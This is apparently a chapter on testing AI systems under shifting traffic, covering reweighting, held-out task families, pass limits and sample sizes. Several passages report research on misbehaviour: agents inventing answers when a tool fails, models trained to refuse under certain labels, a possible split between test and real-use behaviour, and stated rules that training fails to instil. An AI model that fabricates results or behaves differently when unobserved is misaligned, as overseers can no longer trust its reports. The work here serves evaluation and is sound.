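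The slowdown comes from the term $e^{\lambda \ell}$. A higher threshold requires a larger $\lambda$, which gives the largest, rarest losses more influence, until the variance of the term becomes infinite. For losses with an exponential distribution, this happens when the threshold is twice the average loss. At four times the average, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as much data.

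Failure rates cannot exceed 100%, so this result does not apply to them as it stands. It could apply to an agent's losses in money or time, where one mistake may lose a thousand times as much as another. Failure rates pose a milder problem, which reweighting already has with small categories. In the mixture nearest to the task limit, agentic tasks make up 18% of traffic but only 5% of a proportional library.

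### An experiment on future data

In one experiment, Namkoong and colleagues took the position of an analyst in 2015 who wants to predict whether people with low incomes had visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. They used data from a US national health survey with 396 variables per person, and allowed the distribution of ten of these to shift, including employment, health status and the number of home visits by health workers. For each classifier, they trained a second model to estimate the classifier's error rate for people with given values of the ten variables. They set the threshold at an error rate of 44%, about three times the current rate.

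| Classifier | Error rate, 2015 test data | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

LightGBM had the lowest error rate and the lowest stability. On survey data from later years, up to 2018, its performance fell substantially while the other two models held steady. It had relied heavily on the number of home visits, whose distribution changed.

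The measure used only data from 2015, so this is good evidence that it can find a weakness that an average hides. It is weaker evidence that the size of the stability score is informative. On stability, the random forest scored close to LightGBM and far below logistic regression, but in later years it performed about as well as logistic regression. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that the measure may be too conservative for comparisons this fine. A developer could reasonably use it to identify a fragile system, but a modest difference in stability is not a good reason to choose one system over another.

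### The s-value

Statisticians have a related measure for conclusions drawn from data, such as whether a treatment helps. Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how far a distribution must shift before an estimate $\theta$ reaches zero, where its sign could change:

$$s = \sup_P\; e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)} \quad \text{such that } \theta(P) = 0$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution that produced the data. The s-value lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could overturn the conclusion. It measures something that a p-value does not. Gupta and Rothenhäusler calculate s-values ranging from 0 to 0.63 for four well-known small data sets that give the same slope and p-value.

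If $\theta$ is the margin between a pass limit and the current failure rate, the s-value is another way to write the stability above. In the running example, the s-value is 0.97 for safety and 0.89 for task failures.

A second version lets only one variable shift, which shows a tester which variables to monitor. Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied it to a US job programme from the 1970s, in which 722 people were randomly assigned to take part or not. The programme raised later earnings by an estimated $820 on average. The s-value was 0.97 for age, 0.96 for previous earnings and 0.91 for education, so a small change in any of these could have made the average effect zero. It was 0 for marital status, so no change in the share of married participants could have done so. When the researchers applied the estimate to a different group of people, correcting for the three sensitive variables alone worked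 about as well as correcting for all the variables. A developer could use the same approach to decide which attributes of traffic to label every week.

They suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but note that the threshold should depend on the expected shift. For quarterly changes in a task mixture, 0.6 is far too strict because it corresponds to a divergence of 0.51, more than five times the divergence caused by moving ten percentage points of the mixture from coding to agentic tool use.

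### Letting the inputs change as well

All of these measures keep the tasks as they are and change only how often each one occurs. In use, the inputs change too. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, allow both. Each observed example starts with a weight of 1. The search can change the weight to $w$, move the input from $\hat x$ to $x$, or do both, and it looks for the cheapest set of changes that raises the average loss to a threshold. With Kullback-Leibler divergence as the measure of reweighting, the cost for one example is

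$$\theta_1\, w\, \|x - \hat x\|^2 + \theta_2\,(w \ln w - w + 1)$$

The parameter $\theta_1$ sets the penalty for changing inputs, and $\theta_2$ sets the penalty for changing weights. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, the inputs can't change, and the measure reduces to the reweighting measure of Namkoong and colleagues. If $\theta_2$ is infinite, only the inputs can change. The weights must still average 1, and the correct answer for each example must stay the same.

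Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small neural network to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000: ordinary training, training on deliberately altered inputs, and training that gave extra weight to examples with high losses. Both alternatives produced more stable networks than ordinary training. Training on altered inputs gave the most stability when the measure penalized input changes lightly, and giving extra weight to high-loss examples gave the most when it penalized reweighting lightly. They found the same pattern for predictions of public health insurance and of deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. These comparisons show that the measure responds to each kind of shift as intended, but they do not test whether it predicts performance on later data.

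The method can also perturb one feature at a time. In the income task, this showed that the network was unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. The network's accuracy was about 82% overall but 72% for the racial group on which it did worst. Training that perturbed only this feature raised the worst group's accuracy more than training that perturbed all the racial features. The COVID-19 models relied heavily on age, tending to predict survival for the young and death for the old regardless of symptoms. Training separate models for each age group greatly improved the balance of predictions for the youngest and oldest patients.

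Changes in inputs and in task shares can together break a limit that neither would break alone. Suppose people in the running example start to phrase health questions in ways that raise the safety failure rate on those questions from 0.50% to 0.70%. The overall rate rises only to 0.152%, but the breaking distance falls from 6.9 points to 4.9.

### What text and agents would require

Blanchet and colleagues leave language models to future work. The main obstacle is the term $\|x - \hat x\|^2$, which measures the distance between two inputs. Subtraction gives this distance for age or income, but there is no obvious way to measure it for two requests to an assistant. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds only one character, yet it may turn a safe question into a dangerous one. The task stays the same when a request is translated into French, even though every word changes.

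A common choice is the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent the meaning of a text. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares a model's outputs this way and explicitly assumes that pairs of texts people judge equally similar are also equally far apart as embeddings. A tester would need the same to hold for inputs. Lin and colleagues point out that a shift can involve information that is in the text but missing from a model's representation of it. An embedding distance would not register such a shift, even if it were harmful.

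Some evidence suggests that embedding distance is a poor guide to which kinds of shift do more harm. Seegmiller and Preum used embeddings to score the similarity of sets of prompts. Random samples of the same traffic scored 0.96, prompts from different periods 0.54, and prompts from different groups of users 0.61. The user groups were therefore slightly more alike than the periods, but models trained on the wrong user group lost 88% of comparisons with a model trained on the right one, twice the figure for models trained on the wrong period. Part of that gap is probably because the models compared across periods shared some training data. Within the comparisons over time, greater distance did go with worse performance.

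For agents, the measure of distance must also cover their surroundings, such as files, tool results and web pages. Renaming a button may affect a browser agent more than completely rewriting the request. The search is also harder with text, because Blanchet and colleagues find damaging inputs by changing numbers gradually in the direction that raises the loss, and text can't be changed gradually. An edit can also change what counts as a correct answer, so someone has to grade each altered task afresh.

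A cruder version seems feasible now. The tester could write a fixed set of realistic variants of each library task, with changes such as a typing error, a missing detail or a failed tool call, and count each kind of variant as a larger or smaller shift based on how often it occurs in traffic. The search would then adjust the category shares and the choice of variants together. Its result would depend on how these two kinds of change are weighted against each other. Nobody knows the right weighting, so it would be better to report results for several values of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ than a single distance.

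### A distance is not a probability

The breaking distance is the size of the nearest harmful shift. A small breaking distance matters only if traffic might shift in that direction. For example, an assistant that fails badly on tax questions may have a tiny breaking distance in July, even though users are unlikely to start asking more tax questions then.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is easy to misread as a measure of how likely a shift is, because it does bound a sampling probability. If a tester draws $m$ tasks at random from an unchanged mixture, the chance that the sample's category shares imply an average failure rate of $y$ or more is at most $e^{-m I_y}$. With the safety stability of 0.032 and 200 tasks, that bound is about one in 600. A sample of a few hundred labelled tasks that looks like the breaking mixture is therefore strong evidence that traffic has changed. The bound does not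 measure how likely users are to change. For 200,000 tasks it is practically zero, yet real mixtures move by comparable amounts in a single quarter.

The developer has to estimate that likelihood from past traffic and product plans. In the running example, the system breaks its safety limit when agentic tool use reaches about 12.4% of traffic, if the other categories shrink in proportion. The calendar tool should raise that share from 5% to 8%. If later releases added another 3 points every quarter, the system would break the limit in the third quarter, so the developer would have about six months to make agentic tool use safer or slow its growth.

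## Testing kinds of task the system has not met

Reweighting can give a failure rate for any mixture of the tasks in the library, but not for a task the library lacks. Suppose the developer in the running example releases the calendar tool without testing it, and calendar tasks take three points of traffic from writing. If the safety failure rate on those tasks is $r$ per cent, the overall rate in per cent becomes

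$$0.132 + 0.03\,(r - 0.02)$$

The old results are compatible with any $r$ from 0 to 100, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.131% to 3.1%. Testing more library tasks of the old kinds would not narrow that range. By the formula, the developer can show that the system stays within its 0.20% limit by establishing that calendar tasks have a safety failure rate below about 2.3%. That threshold is a little over twice the rate for agentic tool use as a whole.

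It is risky to assume that the system will fail calendar tasks as often as other agentic tasks if the developer has tuned it on the other tools. The developer keeps the library's tasks out of tuning, but they come from the same families as the tuning tasks. Tuning can therefore lower the failure rate in every family the library covers until the rates are nearly equal. Every mixture of those families then has nearly the same overall failure rate, so a worst-case search finds no problem, even if the system would still fail often with a tool it wasn't tuned on.

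In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They compared each model with its earlier version on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. A few models strongly influence these averages. One coding model gained 30 points on coding and lost 23 elsewhere. That loss would account for about 40% of the average loss if all models counted equally.

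The same researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on maths improved coding and vice versa, but neither helped with subjects such as law and medicine. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) reports that training on algorithmic puzzles improved algebra by 29.1% and geometry by 22.3%. Skills therefore transfer to some new families of task, probably those that need similar reasoning, and a tester has to find out which.

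### Leaving whole families out

The procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the tasks into families, for example by tool, topic or type of harm.
2. Leave one family out of training and tuning, and tune the system on the rest.
3. Test the system on the missing family and on familiar families of similar difficulty.
4. Repeat with a different family left out each time.

Public benchmarks often omit the second step. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the official test tasks in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, two simulated worlds for agents, come from the same groups as the training tasks. In its own experiments, agents train on easier groups and are tested on harder ones. This is a stricter test, but a drop in performance could come from the tasks' novelty or their difficulty.

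One way to separate the two is to measure how hard each family was before tuning. Suppose the developer in the running example divides agentic tool use into four equally common families. The developer tunes one copy of the system on all four families and four more copies on three families each, leaving out a different family each time.

| Family (invented data) | Task failures before tuning | Tuned without this family | Tuned on all families |
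|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 38% | 30% | 24% |
| Browser | 42% | 33% | 26% |
| Spreadsheets | 40% | 39% | 25% |
| Files | 36% | 28% | 25% |
| **Average** | **39%** | **32.5%** | **25%** |

Tuning lowers the failure rate by 14 points on average in the families it covers, but by only 6.5 points in a family left out of tuning. A developer who saw only the last column would conclude that the choice of tool hardly matters. For calendar tasks, 32.5% is a better forecast of the failure rate than 25%, provided calendars differ from these four tools about as much as the tools differ from one another.

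The forecast is still rough because it comes from only four families. If failure rates vary roughly normally between families, the 95% range for a fifth family is about 15% to 50%. Testing more families would narrow this range, but adding tasks to each family would hardly help. Even if calendar tasks failed 50% of the time, moving three percentage points of traffic to them from writing tasks would raise the overall task failure rate only to 8.6%, which is below the 10% limit.

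Tuning five copies of a large system is expensive. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trains agents in one environment at a time and tests them on all the others, which gives many comparisons from a few training runs. But a system tuned on a single family may generalise less well than one tuned on many, so the results could understate how well a real product generalises. A developer can also leave out each family in turn when tuning a smaller model, then leave out only one or two when tuning the full system.

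### Changing one thing at a time

A new task family usually differs from the old ones in many ways at once. To find out which differences cause failures, the tester can make small changes to known tasks and run both versions. The tester could rephrase the request, translate it, lengthen it with irrelevant background, split it across several messages, or rename a tool.

The comparison is fair only if the variant has the same correct answer as the original and is no harder. To check the answer, the tester should have someone who has not seen the original solve the variant. If the tool interface has changed, the tester can check that a known solution still works through the new one. To check difficulty, the tester can compare how long people take on each version or how many tool calls a solution needs. The tester can also tune a copy of the system on the variants. If the copy does as well on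 them as the original system does on the original tasks, the variants are probably no harder.

Chance also changes some outcomes. Suppose 75 of 300 agentic tasks fail in their original form and 84 fail after the tester renames a tool. If 30 tasks went from pass to fail and 21 from fail to pass, the failure rate rose by 3 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{30 + 21 - 9^2/300}}{300} \approx 0.024$$

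or 2.4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Running the original tasks twice shows how many outcomes flip when nothing has changed.

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) translated 805 English tasks for agents into eleven languages, leaving code and equations unchanged, and checked the translations unusually carefully. Native speakers reviewed 2,200 translations and judged 94.2% of them "answerable", meaning clear enough to answer as confidently as the English version. The researchers also planted faulty translations to test the reviewers, who reliably caught them. Answerability scores predicted whether an agent would succeed, but scores for fluency and faithfulness did not. It is therefore useful to ask reviewers whether they could still solve the task, as well as whether it reads well.

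Changing the language affected both task performance and safety. One agent completed 47.4% of the everyday assistant tasks in the GAIA benchmark in English, but an average of 35.8% in the other languages. In a separate security test, the share of successful attacks rose from 32.7% to 47.3%. Accuracy on maths and coding tasks hardly changed, probably because most of their input was notation or code.

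Part of the drop seems to come from the translations themselves. When the researchers translated the GAIA tasks back into English before the agent saw them, it completed 42%. The remaining gap probably arose because the two rounds of translation changed or blurred some tasks. Hofman and colleagues attribute it to limits in the agent's reasoning across languages, but the agent was reading English again. If translation does explain the gap, the language itself accounts for about 6 of the 11.6 points lost on GAIA and about 7 of the 14.6 points added to the attack success rate, which is still a substantial effect. The attack figures do not forecast safety failures in ordinary use, but they suggest that a developer whose users speak many languages should test safety in each of them.

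The tools a system uses can also change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about places using simulated tools, then altered the tools. Renaming a field in the tool call or returning results in a different format did little harm. The table shows harder changes. Its first three columns of figures give the difference in accuracy from unchanged tasks, in percentage points.

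| Model | Familiar tool now forbidden | Tool replaced during the task | Order of tools reversed | Impossible tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Trained on examples of correct tool use | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Same, with 30% altered examples | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on a fixed set of tools made the model more sensitive to changes in them. A version trained with reinforcement learning coped better with forbidden and replaced tools but also failed badly when the order was reversed. When a necessary tool broke and had no substitute, the model trained on examples ignored the error message and invented an answer. The reinforcement-learning version often acknowledged the error but still invented an answer. Recording only task failures would miss this dishonesty.

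The altered examples helped mainly with the kinds of change they contained. Training with only the impossible-task examples raised the refusal rate to 99.2%, but accuracy with changed tools was still 32 to 39 points below normal. The near-complete recovery in the last row is therefore weak evidence about changes the training did not cover. The experiment used a small model and simple tasks, so the effects may differ in size for a large general assistant.

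### Harms that are rare in safety training

The types of harm that appear often in safety training may differ from those in users' or testers' requests. In a study of curriculum learning, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took three open models whose built-in safeguards had been removed and trained them to prefer safe responses over unsafe ones. They trained one version of each model on the examples in random order and another in three stages, from easy to hard. An example counted as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe response. They then tested the models on three public collections of mostly harmful requests.

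Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts were 14% of training in total but 39% of the evaluation.

| Harm category | Share of training | Share of evaluation | Harmful responses, random order | Harmful responses, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
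| Sexual abuse of children | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **All rare categories** | **14%** | **39%** | **29.7%** | **7.5%** |
| **All common categories** | **86%** | **61%** | **16.5%** | **4.4%** |

With random ordering, the models gave harmful responses almost twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. The easy-to-hard order reduced harmful responses by 22 percentage points in the rare categories and 12 in the common ones. Kumar and colleagues present this as a larger gain where there was the least training data. But both rates fell by about three quarters, so harmful responses were still about 1.7 times as frequent in the rare categories.

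The shift in categories had a fairly small effect by itself. Weighting the random-order rates by the training shares gives about 18% harmful responses, compared with 22% when weighting by the evaluation shares. The prompts also differed within categories. A classifier could tell the evaluation prompts from the training prompts almost perfectly, so even the common categories did not contain familiar requests.

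The study does not prove that rarity caused the higher failure rates, because some categories may be harder than others. The rarest one, child sexual abuse, produced no failures. GPT-4o-mini assigned the categories and judged the responses. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses labeled as safe, so the true failure rates are probably somewhat higher. The rare categories were present in training, so the results are weak evidence about types of harm that are absent from it.

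### Rules that training describes but does not demonstrate

Developers cannot show a model the right behaviour for every situation. Some therefore use alignment midtraining, in which they train the model on many documents about its intended rules or values before training it on examples of the right behaviour. They hope the model will apply those rules or values in situations the examples do not cover.

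Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where a model assigns crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven clauses. Some models were first trained on documents describing all seven clauses, and all were then trained on examples demonstrating only five. Both groups learned those five fully. On the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gain was smaller when the documents described these two clauses without showing anyone following them. A tester who checked only the five demonstrated clauses would have found no difference between models trained with and without the documents.

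In another experiment, every training example was consistent with both following the charter and making the most profit. When the two later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter beforehand. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter reduced compliance to 13%. Yet in conversation, the two versions of the model described and endorsed the charter about equally. Asking a model about its rules is therefore a poor substitute for testing it in situations where the rules matter. A developer should also repeat the tests on held-out families after any further tuning, however small.

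A second setting gave a similar result. The models were first trained on text about "Python 4", a fictional programming language, and then on examples of four of its rules but not of four others. As the second stage went on, models of every size tested followed the other four rules less often.

Both settings are simple, and the researchers usually trained only one model per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They also used published methods, which may be worse than those the leading companies use. But Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on documents about Claude's principles improved its behaviour in held-out safety tests, even after later reinforcement learning. The method can therefore help in unfamiliar situations, but a developer has to measure how much it helps in each case.

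### Models built to fail outside their training

In the studies above, skills or rules carried over only partly. Training in one context can also make a model worse in another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built models to behave this way in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*.

The researchers first taught a small Gemma model two patterns of behaviour, called Alice and Bob. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question labelled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with the same questions used under both labels. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. After this training, the model responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers.

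Training on label A raised accuracy under that label from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but lowered accuracy under label B from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

A simple model explains why. Suppose the system is a mixture of fixed behaviours $p_i$ with weights $a_i$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_i a_i\,p_i(y \mid x), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

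Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Let $g_i$ be the average reward that behaviour $i$ earns on the training tasks. If training adjusts only the values $\eta_i$, following the gradient of the average reward, then

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = a_i\Big(g_i - \sum_j a_j g_j\Big)$$

Training strengthens behaviours that earn more reward than average and weakens those that earn less. Alice earns rewards under label A, while Bob refuses and earns none, so Alice becomes the dominant behaviour. Alice's refusals under label B persist because no training example penalises them.

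The researchers repeated the experiment with six labels and 20 behaviours. In each behaviour, the model answered questions under three of the labels and refused under the other three. Training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy under those labels to about 60% and lowered it to zero under the other three. The main result also held for other models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels.

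In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 improved answers for 2025, and further training on 2026 improved answers for 2026, but accuracy on questions marked 2027 stayed at zero. A developer who regularly retrained and tested such a system on the latest traffic would see good results each time, then find that it failed on the next year's tasks. A tester can check for this fault by changing the dates in known tasks, provided the correct answers don't depend on the date.

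These experiments show that a model can do well in training and still fail completely elsewhere, even on tasks it is able to do. They also give testers a known fault to check their methods against. If a test that holds out a whole family of tasks cannot detect the refusals under label B, it is not sensitive enough.

These results do not show that ordinary models contain such separate behaviours, or how often training selects among them. The researchers first taught the model to refuse under particular labels, and reinforcement learning then favoured a behaviour that already included those refusals. Ordinary training does not deliberately teach this, and its contexts are rarely marked so clearly. However, models can often distinguish a test from real use, so a similar split between their behaviour in tests and in real use is conceivable.

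### Equal scores and stronger models

Two systems with equal test scores may perform differently on new tasks. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, trained two simple linear models to estimate temperature from partly different sets of air sensors. On later data, the models had similar average errors, about equally reliable uncertainty estimates, and equal robustness to added noise. Yet their temperature estimates differed systematically, in a way that depended on the true temperature, so their average errors could diverge if the mix of warm and cold days changed. These were not language models, and giving them different sensors made some difference in their estimates likely.

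In a closer example, Kumar and colleagues tested two versions of the model Qwen3-8B. On held-out examples from the training data, the two versions ranked the safe response above the unsafe one 86.1% and 86.0% of the time. On AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the first gave harmful responses to 45.9% of prompts and the second to 17.1%, a gap that could not be seen in the held-out results. The novelty of the requests may not explain the whole gap, because the held-out test measured the model's preference between given responses, while AdvBench measured the model's own answers.

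Evidence also suggests that models are more robust on tasks they do well. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions from six datasets, with each question in 24 versions that had changes such as rewording, random characters or different example answers. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer in every version. Average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On IMDB, an easy test of whether film reviews are positive, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. If their errors had fallen at random across the versions, they would have been consistent on only 33% to 54%.

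That strong correlation comes partly from comparing very easy datasets with very hard ones, so it is less useful for choosing between two systems with similar scores. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the larger and smaller gpt-oss models differed by one point in performance, but one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. The study also tested only light changes that preserved the meaning, and it did not test tool use.

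Stronger models are not always more stable under larger changes. When Hofman and colleagues ran all their agents on the same newer model, GPT-5-mini, performance improved overall, but the gaps between English and other languages stayed about as large. Kumar and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models with ordinary safety training gave more harmful responses to unfamiliar requests than smaller ones did, though they trained only one model of each size.

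A developer can reasonably do less testing of light rewording on tasks where the system scores high. In the running example, the task failure rate is 4% for writing and 25% for agentic tool use, so writing probably needs fewer reworded variants. It is not safe to rely on high scores in this way for new tools, new languages or harmful requests. The developer should test each system directly on these, even if its usual scores match those of the system it replaces.

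## Choosing sample sizes and pass limits

A system can look stable because the tester ran too few tasks. Suppose its task failure rate rises from 10% to 14% when the mixture shifts. If the tester runs 300 tasks from each mixture, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level will miss this increase about 67% of the time. With 100 tasks from each, it will miss the increase about 86% of the time. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of stability, because running fewer tasks makes that result more likely.

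### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The tester assumes that the rise in the failure rate is unacceptable, and passes the system only if the data rule that out:

1. Before the test, fix the margin $\delta$, which is the largest acceptable rise.
2. Estimate the rise, $\hat D$, and its standard error.
3. Calculate the upper confidence bound, $\hat D + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE}$.
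4. Pass the system only if this bound is below $\delta$.

If the true rise is $\delta$ or more, the system passes at most about 5% of the time. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice and uses a stricter error rate of 2.5%.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compared the two kinds of rule in simulations. The updated model was better than the old one in 31 categories and worse in one, where the harm exceeded the tolerance by a tenth. With 512 examples per category, a rule that blocked the update only when it detected significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The first figure is so high partly because the harm was so close to the tolerance. But in a separate calculation where the harm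 was four times the tolerance, the first rule still released the update 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

A non-inferiority test also blocks good systems when data are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model in every run because the samples were too small to show that any update was safe.

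### How many tasks the test needs

Suppose the tester draws $n$ tasks from each of two mixtures and the true failure rate is $p$ in both. The difference between the measured rates then has a variance of $2p(1-p)/n$. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

| Failure rate | Margin, in percentage points | Tasks in each sample |
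|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | About 2,800 |
| 10% | 1 | About 11,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | About 49,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | About 309,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks. An error rate of 2.5% instead of 5% raises the first figure to about 3,500. All four figures assume that the true failure rate has not changed. If it has risen from 10% to 11%, it is only one point below the limit set by a two-point margin, and the tester needs about 11,600 tasks in each sample.

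Developers can save many of these runs when they compare two versions of a system, because both versions can attempt the same tasks. Tasks that are hard for both then affect both rates equally. If the two versions get different results on a share $f$ of tasks, and neither is better overall, the required number of tasks is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 f}{\delta^2}$$

If the failure rate is 10%, the margin is two points and the two versions get different results on 6% of tasks, about 930 tasks are enough. Each version has to run all of them, so the total is about 1,900 runs instead of 5,600. If the developer already has the old version's results, it needs only about 930 new runs.

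If the developer chose the old version because it scored well on those tasks, luck probably raised its score. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that this is the safer error, because it makes the new version look worse by comparison. They prove that, under certain conditions, reusing the old results does not increase the risk of approving an update that is no better. Their proof covers tests of whether an update is an improvement, but not tests with a margin.

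Pairing barely reduces the number of tasks needed if failures are rare and random. If each version fails on a random 0.1% of responses, the two will hardly ever fail on the same task. They will then disagree on nearly 0.2% of tasks, and the tester will still need about 49,000 tasks.

A tester cannot pair tasks from two different mixtures, but reweighting also makes the comparison more precise because the same results enter both averages. In the running example, moving ten points of traffic from writing to agentic tool use raises the task failure rate by 2.1 percentage points. With a library of 2,000 tasks and at least 300 per category, the standard error of that rise is 0.26 points, less than half that of either overall rate.

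These formulas use a normal approximation, which is unreliable when only a few outcomes differ. Chen and Li show that bad updates can pass approximate tests more often than intended. Their exact test treats each changed outcome as a coin toss. If a new version fixes seven tasks and breaks one, the chance that a fair coin would give a result at least that good is 9/256, or 3.5%.

### When safety failures are rare

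A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* applies this to public safety tests. If a system gives no harmful responses to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%. A system with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to the 520 prompts 59% of the time.

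In the running example, 1,500 tasks with no safety failures would show that the failure rate is below the 0.20% limit. But the system's true rate is 0.132%, so it would have only a 14% chance of getting through them without a failure. A larger test that allows some failures is much fairer. With 24,000 tasks and up to 36 allowed failures, the system would pass about 80% of the time, while a system with a true rate of 0.20% would pass less than 5% of the time.

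Comparing two systems takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. According to the same paper, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts for each system, whereas 299 prompts without a failure are enough to show that a single system's rate is below 1%.

### Oversampling risky tasks

A tester can find more failures with the same number of tasks by drawing more of them from risky groups. Giving each of those tasks less weight keeps the estimate of the overall failure rate correct on average. In the running example, drug-dose questions make up 1% of traffic and have a safety failure rate of 4.1%. If the tester raises them to 10% of the sample, each one counts one tenth as much as in a plain average, and every other task counts 1.1 times as much.

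The estimated failure rate depends on the weight given to each task group, which should match its share of traffic. If drug-dose questions have grown to 3% of traffic at the expense of other health questions, the true safety failure rate is 0.212%. A tester who still weights them at 1% will estimate 0.132% and pass the system. Running more tasks would only make the wrong figure look more precise. The tester should calculate the shares from recent traffic and repeat the calculation with the highest plausible share of each risky group.

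Oversampling can also make the estimate unreliable if the tester misjudges which tasks are risky. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test tasks come from the riskiest 10% of traffic, leaving 1,000 to represent the other 90%. Each failure among those 1,000 then adds 0.09 percentage points to the estimate, almost half the safety limit. Including enough ordinary tasks prevents one unexpected failure from deciding the result.

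### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are too rare to observe even with oversampling, or too dangerous to provoke deliberately. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, study a method that tries to forecast them. The method gives each test input a risk score, based for example on the probability of a harmful response. It fits a straight line to the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, then extends the line to the much larger number of inputs expected in deployment.

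In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and the method forecast the highest probability of a leak. When the test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, the forecast's squared error in log-probability was 3.08. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts came from the others, the error rose to 13.83. This means the typical forecast went from being wrong by a factor of about 6 to a factor of about 40.

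This shift was much larger than moderate, since the two sets of prompts had no family in common. However, the method can also fail without a deliberate shift. For all eleven models tested on real prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. Extra training to make the password model's failures easier to forecast reduced the squared error about 59-fold, even with different prompt families. But that training required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer may not have before the shift.

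Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that if the system handles enough tasks, two task distributions can be extremely close in Kullback-Leibler divergence and still differ by any amount in their highest risk scores. A small shift can therefore make the worst response much worse while barely changing the average failure rate, so a pass limit on the average does not protect against this.

### Why related tasks count for less

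All the sample sizes above assume independent tasks. Tasks from the same template, user or software project tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one provides less new information. If every source supplies $m$ tasks and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes from the same source, the effective number of tasks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the running example's 300 agentic tasks would be equivalent to only about 158 independent ones. The reduction can be much larger. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) analyses 25,028 records of partial reasoning from 500 questions, for which this kind of formula gives an effective sample size of only 812.

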